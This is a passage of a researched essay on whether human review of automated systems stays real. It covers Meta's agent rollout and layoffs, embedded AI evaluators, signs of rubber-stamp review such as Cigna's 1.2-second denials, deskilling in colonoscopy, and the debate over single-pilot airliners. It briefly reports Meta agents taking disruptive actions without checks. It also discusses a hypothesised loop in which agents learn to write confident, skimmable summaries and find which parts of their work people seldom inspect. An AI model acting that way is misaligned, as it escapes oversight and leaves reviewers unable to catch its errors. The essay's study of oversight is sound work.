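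In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. According to a staff memo reported by Business Insider, moving from manual to automated reviews had made results more accurate and reliable. Outsiders would need the error rates of both kinds of review to judge that claim. Within five months, a plan that Meta had presented as a way to focus its experts' attention had contributed to job cuts among its risk staff.

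### Project OT

In January 2026 Meta's leaders drew up a much larger plan, Project OT ("Organisation Transformation"). AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee it, according to a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Executives explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%. Meta later confirmed the figure but said it had never meant to cut the whole company by that much.

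The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes a Meta plan to replace product teams of 10 to 20 people with "pods" of no more than five. Meta planned one round of layoffs for May and another for November. On the night of 19 May, Mark Zuckerberg halted planning for the second round. The first went ahead the next morning and eliminated a tenth of the company's jobs.

Agents had greatly increased the amount of code at Meta, but the benefit to users was much smaller. Internal posts gave these changes from a year earlier:

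| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features for users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time spent responding to those incidents | +70% |

The first two rows imply about 2.4 times as many code changes for each new feature, all of which a person or a program had to check. Incidents per code change fell by more than half, and incidents per feature barely changed. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different posts and may cover different parts of the company, but the average change may not have become more dangerous. Meta had far more changes to handle, and each incident took longer to resolve.

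Some incidents were of a new kind. A post in April warned that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Orosz reports that some teams had also lost the people who knew their systems best, because Meta had moved them to producing training data for AI. He estimates that a team needs at least six engineers to take turns responding to emergencies properly, which is more than a pod has.

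Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Employees were in open revolt, partly over software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents. The share of staff with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in its half-year survey. Productivity gains were disappointing, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. The 220% and 36% figures come from a June post, which can't have prompted the May decision, although infrastructure teams had been raising concerns since March.

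The move from people to machines can stop, at least for a while, and even partly reverse. Meta paused the tracking software and let some engineers return to their old teams, TechSpot reports. But by June at least 11 units had adopted pods, and AI had taken over about half of the moderation requests that Meta used to send to people. Engineers who can easily find work elsewhere were probably better able to resist than contract moderators.

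The pause may not last. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as quickly as expected over the previous four months, but should still bring benefits within three to six months. Meta has promised no further company-wide layoffs in 2026, but that promise doesn't cover cuts to particular teams or any layoffs after December. If the agents improve as Zuckerberg expects, Meta will again have a financial reason to shrink its teams.

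### Outside evaluators move in

Employees can warn that oversight is failing, but they depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to what its own employees have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

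OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Broad access makes it easier to find problems nobody thought to look for. Four organisations may bring a wider range of expertise, but a problem could fall outside all of their agreed scopes. When companies release new models every few months, a delayed report might appear after customers have moved on to the next one. Both arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell how often the companies will use these powers.

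The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because their powers come from the law, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Six people could not check the work of thousands of agents, but they can test whether the company's own checks work, for instance by finding out how many dangerous commands its classifier misses and whether anyone follows up on the ones it catches.

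## How to tell that human review has become a formality

Outside evaluators at an AI company, like managers in any automated workplace, can't tell from a record of approvals whether reviewers studied each case or clicked through it. The numbers a company already collects, such as how often reviewers overrule the machine and how long they take, can raise suspicion, but each also has an innocent explanation. Planting known errors among real cases gives a much clearer answer, as airports have done for years with images of weapons. Taking the machine away for a while can show whether people have lost skill, though the medical evidence on that is mixed.

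### Two explanations for one override rate

Suppose a team reviews 10,000 machine decisions a month, and its monthly overrides have fallen from 400 to 100. If every override corrects a real error, and the machine originally made 500 errors a month, the reviewers were catching 80% of them at first. Two very different changes could explain the drop.

| | Before | The machine improved | The reviewers stopped looking |
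|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 500 | 125 | 500 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Overrides | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 25 | 400 |

A manager who sees 100 overrides cannot tell from that number alone whether the model is strong or the review is ceremonial. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns against confusing the two and calls ceremonial review "fictional human oversight".

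To find out which it is, the manager can plant 100 known errors among the month's cases and make sure none takes effect. Reviewers who still catch 80% of errors will find about 80 of them, and those who catch 20% will find about 20. Chance could shift either result by about eight, far too little to confuse the two. Dividing the reviewers' 100 overrides by the catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors the machine is making, which is 125 if the rate is 80% and 500 if it is 20%.

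This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the machine has made 200 errors and 100 have got through, not 25. The test also needs some cases that the manager knows to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find all 100 planted errors. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual, because people are better at finding things that turn up more often, and adding 100 errors to a pile that contains 125 nearly doubles the number. That is good for safety, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors if the planting stops.

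### Weapons in the baggage

Airport screeners take this kind of test while they work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. Hofer and Schwaninger describe a message that also tells screeners when they have missed a projected item.

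In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering nearly 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. They first calculated how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a weak one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough comparison of groups, and reaching it in the first six months took 93 images per screener. When a score can affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images, or about 12,300 bags at the airport's projection rate of 2.9%.

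By the last six months, the same precision would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them saw. Average scores had risen above 90%, so screeners differed too little for the images to distinguish them well. The data can't show whether screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of them in nearly 1,200 of these covert tests. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners scored higher on projected images than on real items, so one who finds 90% of the projections should expect to find fewer than 90% of real weapons. Some projections look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. An earlier study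 had found a modest link between scores on the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

Projected images therefore seem useful for comparing screeners and tracking changes over time, but they make detection look better than it is. At least at this airport, they also don't measure false alarms. Once the system reveals that a bag contains no projection, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues think airports still need covert tests.

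These screeners searched the bags themselves, without a machine recommending a decision. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came closer to testing oversight of AI, but each tester encountered only one planted command, so it can't show whether planting them regularly would keep people alert.

### Seconds per case

Time per decision is most informative when it is too short for anyone to have reviewed the case. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PXDX to check whether each claim was for a test or treatment the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, since many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending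 an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

At that speed, doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that making doctors review every claim by hand would have been inefficient, and that PXDX had saved billions of dollars.

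Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures on the denials can't have added much medical judgment. That doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since the list could have been right in most cases. Cigna had also previously paid for at least one of the tests on the list without looking at the file. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

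Cigna wrongly denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have had one documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Few patients appeal. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Across US insurers, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021, according to a programme on OPB, a public broadcaster. A manager who took the small number of appeals as proof of careful review would have been misled.

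A longer average is also weak evidence of care. A reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else, and an average of two minutes could come from one case that took an hour and 29 that took almost no time. It helps to check whether difficult cases take longer than easy ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest using this check on people who supervise AI agents. If someone spends 40 seconds on a one-line change and 40 seconds on a plan with 30 steps, they are probably not reading the plan. Citigroup's trader dismissed a long list of warnings with the same single click that would have dismissed one. However, an expert can sometimes see at a glance what is wrong with a complicated case, so similar times for easy and difficult cases are a reason to look closer but don't prove that the review is careless.

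A manager can calculate the most time a reviewer could have spent on the average case, without timing anyone, by dividing the reviewer's working hours by the number of cases. One Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. If she had worked 160 hours and done nothing else, she would have had an average of 9.6 seconds for each claim.

A reviewer's daily total can be manageable even if it includes bursts in which nobody could keep up. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of projected threat images in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff changed position about every 20 minutes.

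### What people can do without the machine

How often reviewers override the machine can't show whether they would cope if it failed. In a study by Casner, airline pilots had little trouble flying by hand but lost track of the flight without their computers. A company would discover this kind of weakness only by taking the computers away.

In medicine, the best-known test of this kind concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some systems now use AI to mark possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare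 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with similar ones, also done without AI, from the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients they later examined without it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

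*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
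| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before they started using it, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors who used it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined because of it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without examining how each trial chose its doctors.

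The Polish study also has a serious complication, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the study's second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap because inspection time can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient hardly changed.

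The two results may still be compatible. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same weeks, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study found.

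*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better when they later worked independently, though the study included only six people.

A lower score without AI isn't always a reason for concern, either. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that because the AI reliably handles part of the search, doctors may be putting their effort elsewhere, such as inspecting more of the bowel. They consider this dangerous only if the hospital loses the skills it would need when the AI fails or misleads. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice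 without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to raise a hypothesis for better trials to test.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that discovered by accident that its accountants had lost a skill. They had relied for years on software that automated one of their processes, and when the firm replaced it with a less automated program, they could no longer do the work. They and their managers may not have noticed the decline earlier, because the software had kept producing results.

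Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a vicious circle. People who rely on automation become complacent, so they pay less attention to their work, put less effort into maintaining their skills, and check the output less carefully. As their understanding shrinks, they depend more on the software. This is a case study of one firm, so it can't show how common the problem is. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and blamed complacency. He may have been right about the benefits. Losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it, but these accountants still needed theirs because they were responsible for the work.

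### Permission to stop and freedom to disagree

Some signs concern the organisation rather than the reviewer, such as having no particular person who may stop the system, or no agreed grounds for doing so. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone responsible for the safety of the whole system and setting in advance the failure thresholds that trigger a halt or a return to an earlier version. Knight Capital's staff had no such rules when their trading system malfunctioned.

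Reviewers can have formal authority without being able to use it, though. Cigna's doctors were officially in charge of every denial, but they did not see the patient records they would have needed to disagree. It is more revealing to ask when somebody last stopped the system, how long it took and what happened to that person. If nobody ever has, there may have been no reason to, so a company would need a drill to find out whether the procedure works.

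Whether disagreeing puts a reviewer at a disadvantage is harder to observe. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PXDX cases. Doctors who opened files would have fallen behind, so the scorecard discouraged disagreement without mentioning it. The Polish job centres' rule on justifying changes had a similar effect.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage careful review and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the machine's output is approved. The lack of a written penalty is weak evidence that reviewers feel free to object, since they may worry about annoying a manager or delaying colleagues. But rewarding reviewers for overrides would give them a reason to reverse correct decisions.

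### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at Data & Society, a research institute. In an August 2026 paper, they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They accept Bainbridge's argument about lost skills and think AI agents make the problem worse in several ways.

People who use an agent usually have to supervise it too. While trying to finish their own task, they must judge whether each step is safe, follow a plan that may change, and keep track of reasoning, tool calls and results that arrive faster than anyone can read. Most people cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its stated plan or assuming that code is right if it passes its tests. Each shortcut saves effort but also removes a chance to practise the judgment that supervision requires.

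Developers may then train later versions of the agent on these people's approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training rewards the agent for writing such summaries, and users get even less help finding mistakes. An agent might also learn which parts of its work people seldom inspect.

Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility but don't measure it in a real product. Much of their other evidence concerns people who use AI for writing, programming or diagnosis, which isn't quite the same as overseeing it. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often as a session went on, but that shows attention fading over hours, not a lasting loss of ability. The Norwegian doctors lost no measurable skill after months with AI, which is a reason to doubt the claim. It is plausible for people who mostly approve an agent's work and rarely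 do any themselves, but no one has established how fast their ability declines or whether it recovers.

Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction.** Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer, better decisions.** The agent has fixed limits, software checks whatever needs no judgment, and people review related actions together.
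- **Monitoring.** The company follows review times and override rates, and plants known errors. A reviewer who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Scheduling.** Breaks, rotation and shifts limit fatigue.
- **Job design.** Reviewers have the right expertise and a reason to do the job well.

One new monitoring idea is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since someone who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. Another is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired, which could reveal the feedback loop. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer's judgment at the time, so they can still help after that judgment has weakened.

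The first of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user is expected to give permission, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That speed is a reason not to wait, but it also means today's findings about reviewers may not apply to next year's tools.

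Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people often don't read explanations closely. No screen design can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that companies often train models on human ratings, which are less useful if the raters have stopped paying attention. This reply works against ending human oversight altogether, but it is less persuasive as a defence of any particular approval step, because software can already do some of the checking better than people. The people who make this reply accept that point when they propose letting software handle whatever needs no judgment.

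### How a formality becomes normal

Human review usually lapses gradually. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of process in 1997. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts it, crossing the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes an accident likely. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. As Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* explains, both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary, through many small adjustments that each make sense locally.

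People feel the economic and workload boundaries every day, but they often can't see the accident boundary. Most organisations have several layers of protection, so dropping one check usually has no visible effect. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each case, and the time falls by 5% a month. After two years they spend less than three minutes. The decline is clear when compared with the original ten minutes, but a manager who compares each month only with the one before will probably miss it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced this kind of drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the explanation is coherent but not how often such drift happens.

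The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in 1996 why people inside an organisation may not see the change as a problem. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers examined the damage each time and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Those involved had mostly followed their own procedures, so a compliance check would have found little wrong.

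When a team has approved cases for a year without opening the files and nothing bad has followed, a new employee can learn that this is how the job works. But if serious errors are rare or come to light late, a year without apparent harm is little evidence that the practice is safe.

But some human reviews are a formality from the start. Cigna deliberately designed its process for fast denials, and a former executive said the company's lawyers approved the idea after colleagues wondered whether it was legal. Someone looking for a slow decline would have missed the problem, because the process had never included a real review.

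### Tested signals and proposed ones

| Signal | Evidence so far | How it can go wrong as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Scores predicted covert-test results at one airport | Reviewers learn to recognise the fakes |
| Override rate | Easy to record, but ambiguous | Reviewers change trivial details |
| Time per decision | Exposes extreme cases; no established minimum | Reviewers leave cases open |
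| Review time against difficulty | Mainly a proposal for AI agents | Reviewers slow down only on cases marked difficult |
| Cases per reviewer | Detection fell quickly under high workload at airports | Managers count staff who do little reviewing |
| Performance without the machine | Measured in pilots and doctors, with mixed results | People rehearse for the test |
| Power to stop the system | Mostly proposed, with support from past failures | The power exists, but nobody dares use it |
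| Penalties for disagreement | Support from individual cases; no standard measure | Informal pressure replaces written rules |
| Requests for more evidence | New proposal | Reviewers open documents without reading them |

The last column illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Kasneci and Kasneci want a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, which would prevent reviews as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds. But if the minimum is two minutes, the company's records will soon show that every case took at least two minutes, and the company can no longer use review time to tell who is paying attention. The rule may still be worth having, but the company would then need another signal.

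Monitoring can also make reviewers behave worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who expects a bad score to affect their pay may flag harmless cases to be safe, or look for fake cases instead of thinking about the real ones. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, though it can take hundreds of images to measure one person reliably.

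Measuring the team instead of each reviewer avoids some of this. If ten reviewers share 100 planted errors, each sees about ten, which is far too few to judge anyone fairly. But all 100 together are enough to tell whether the team catches 80% of them or 20%.

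## Commitments to keep people in charge, and how they held under cost pressure

A company that finds its reviewers inattentive can hire more of them, give them practice or slow down the screen they work on, but these measures cost money. Sometimes a law, a contract or the company's own promise already obliges it to pay for them. Such commitments are easiest to make while a machine is new and few people trust it. The pressure to drop them grows as the machine improves, because the reviewers then seem to do less for the same pay.

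Commitments have held best when the party that would save money by dropping them can't do so alone, and when other people can easily see a breach. Europe's requirement for two airline pilots is the clearest case. Manufacturers asked regulators to relax it, and the regulators replied that someone would first have to show that one pilot is as safe as two, which nobody has yet done. But a commitment can also last too long and keep a person in a job that a machine does better.

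### Who wanted one pilot in the cruise, and why

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service, and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns sleeping while two stay in the cockpit. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of large aircraft that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO.

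The manufacturers argued that cockpits were already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given some new equipment, procedures and training. Airbus said crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". Francis (2025) acknowledges in *RCO Update*, an article for a union that opposes the change, that supporters also say it would reduce fatigue. These arguments present automation as a complement to pilots, who would indeed get more chances to sleep. But the aim was also to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, the main report of the study EASA commissioned.

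The idea had precedents. A pilot may already nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, and many small private jets need only one pilot. Some small aircraft can land by themselves if the pilot collapses.

Pilots' unions saw the proposal to have one pilot in the cruise as a plan to cut costs. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) argues that it would be a step toward having one pilot throughout the flight. It adds that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which shows that pilots are useful but not how often the second pilot changed the outcome. ALPA has an interest in the outcome, since smaller crews would mean fewer jobs for its members. Manufacturers have the opposite interest, because an aircraft that needs fewer pilots is easier to sell.

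The savings are less certain than this dispute suggests. Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights because the law limits how long each may work. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that legislators would relax those limits for eMCO, and expected that without such a change it would bring new equipment and training costs but no economic benefit. ALPA believes that stretching the limits is the whole purpose of eMCO. If so, permission to fly alone would soon have created pressure to extend pilots' working hours too.

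### What it takes to prove equal safety

In December 2023 EASA published *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, its terms for writing new rules. The stated goal was to allow flying with one pilot in the cruise, provided that this was at least as safe as flying with two. This condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the second pilot.

Accident records can't easily meet that burden. ALPA counts seven fatal accidents in 31 million airline flights worldwide in 2022, or one in about 4.4 million. If something has not happened in *n* attempts, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. So even with no fatal accidents, it would take about 13 million one-pilot flights to show that they were no more dangerous than the average flight of 2022. Airlines could not make those flights without the permission that the data were supposed to justify.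 By contrast, the 1981 task force in the US already had records for both crew sizes.

The researchers, a team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, therefore listed what the second pilot does and asked whether anything else could do each task as well. Starting in late 2022, they reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots, and ran two experiments in Airbus simulators in which one pilot flew alone while the other rested. The solo period could last two and a half hours.

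### What the second pilot does

A second pilot notices when the first falls ill. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots needed 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues use this as the standard for any replacement. They found no equipment that meets it. A colleague can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd decision, and can ask about it. Pilots would probably reject sensors that record heart or brain activity as too intrusive. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but might come too late, and some cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

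*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which only one pilot is aboard. It cites US records from the 1980s of 32 incapacitated pilots on charter and similar flights. Those cases led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51 cases of incapacitation.

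Milder problems seem fairly common. European pilots who answered the survey had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once in every 50 ten-hour flights. The questionnaire did not define the term, and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion.

Flying alone may also make pilots more tired. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and those flying said they were bored.

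Meanwhile the backup pilot is asleep, and may think less clearly than usual for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. In the simulator, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period, which is fairly reassuring. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. A real emergency could begin while that pilot is still asleep. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

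A rule could keep a pilot who has just woken from taking part until fully alert. Most pilots in the experiment struggled to follow such a rule, and several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially for a captain whose aircraft is in trouble.

The pilots also check each other's work. One pilot in the experiments, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, made a mistake in choosing where to divert. The pair corrected it only after the second pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could check decisions like this one.

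Even toilet breaks were a problem, because the lone pilot has to stay strapped in for the whole solo period and healthy pilots go, on average, a little over two hours between visits.

### The verdict and what followed

In June 2025 Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated. They did not show that one pilot is more dangerous, although they expected crews to detect incapacitation later.

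EASA limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It thereby partly accepts an objection that a manufacturer could fairly make, that the researchers judged today's cockpit when Airbus was proposing a better one. But the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could check whether those systems would work. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus as a participant in only the last of the study's three workshops. The lack of detail would have helped the manufacturers if the burden of proof had been on the unions instead, because the unions would have had to show that equipment they had never seen was inadequate.

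EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It now wants evidence from ordinary two-pilot flights that new cockpit systems are beneficial before it considers smaller crews. That order is sensible because an alarm that detects pilot incapacitation can build up a track record while a second pilot is there to notice what it misses.

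The delay may also hold back some automation that could help crews of two. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, writes that advanced automation such as Airbus's Dragonfly project may remain in research for years. Manufacturers may have less reason to finish this technology if it doesn't save airlines a salary.

Other AI systems are still coming to the cockpit. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September 2026 a company called Kairós promoted one with the assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Boeing had presented automation as a help to pilots when it designed cockpits without a flight engineer.

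The unions don't consider the matter settled. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign for two-person crews, bringing in flight attendants, ground staff and air traffic controllers, some of whom have staffing disputes of their own. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* cites a 2024 resolution that commits the federation to opposing any future cut in crew requirements, which, taken literally, includes cuts that the evidence supports.

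### Removing the pilot first

Some of Cessna's Citation business jets require two pilots. In 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Cessna an exemption that allowed one pilot to fly them, subject to conditions. The FAA knew of no data showing that this was less safe, expected it to save operators money, and said the exemption would provide data for future rules. The FAA later extended the scheme to flight schools, which could train pilots, test them and approve them to fly without a second pilot.

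In 2024 the FAA began a review after learning that some schools were offering training under other schools' exemptions. It found incomplete records, falsified tests, and flight training that had been done in a ground-based device. In one category of school, it cancelled or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 holders, according to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). The FAA ended the scheme in September 2026.

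The FAA also reports that these aircraft, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations designed for one pilot. This is weak evidence about the value of a second pilot. The FAA divided accidents by the number of aircraft, not by flights or hours, so heavier use could explain some of the difference. It also compared one-pilot flights only with other one-pilot flights, which can't show what a second pilot would have prevented. Business aviation groups have asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

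Anyone could check the FAA's earlier requirement by looking into the cockpit, but the conditions that replaced it depended on honest training records. The schools also had no further contact with the pilots they approved, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

### Practice that nobody counts

Keeping two pilots in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that they can still fly without the automation. In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert that encouraged hand flying in suitable conditions, because it had seen handling errors increase. Airlines did not have to follow the alert or report how much their pilots flew by hand. Three years later, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not made sure that training paid enough attention to the skill.

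The FAA also adopted a binding rule in 2013, after Congress demanded better training in response to a crash near Buffalo, New York, that killed 50 people. Since March 2019, the rule has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the two things the crew of Air France 447 failed to do.

Simulator sessions are less likely to be cut than hand flying on ordinary flights, even though they are expensive and hand flying costs very little, because the law requires them and an inspector can ask to see the records. Hand flying, which Bainbridge recommended as everyday practice, still depends on each airline's policy and each pilot's inclination. But a training record doesn't prove that the practice worked, as Casner's study suggested.

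### Screens that make people think first

Software can also prompt reviewers to use their own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with either an explanation or the AI's confidence level. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or had to wait for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

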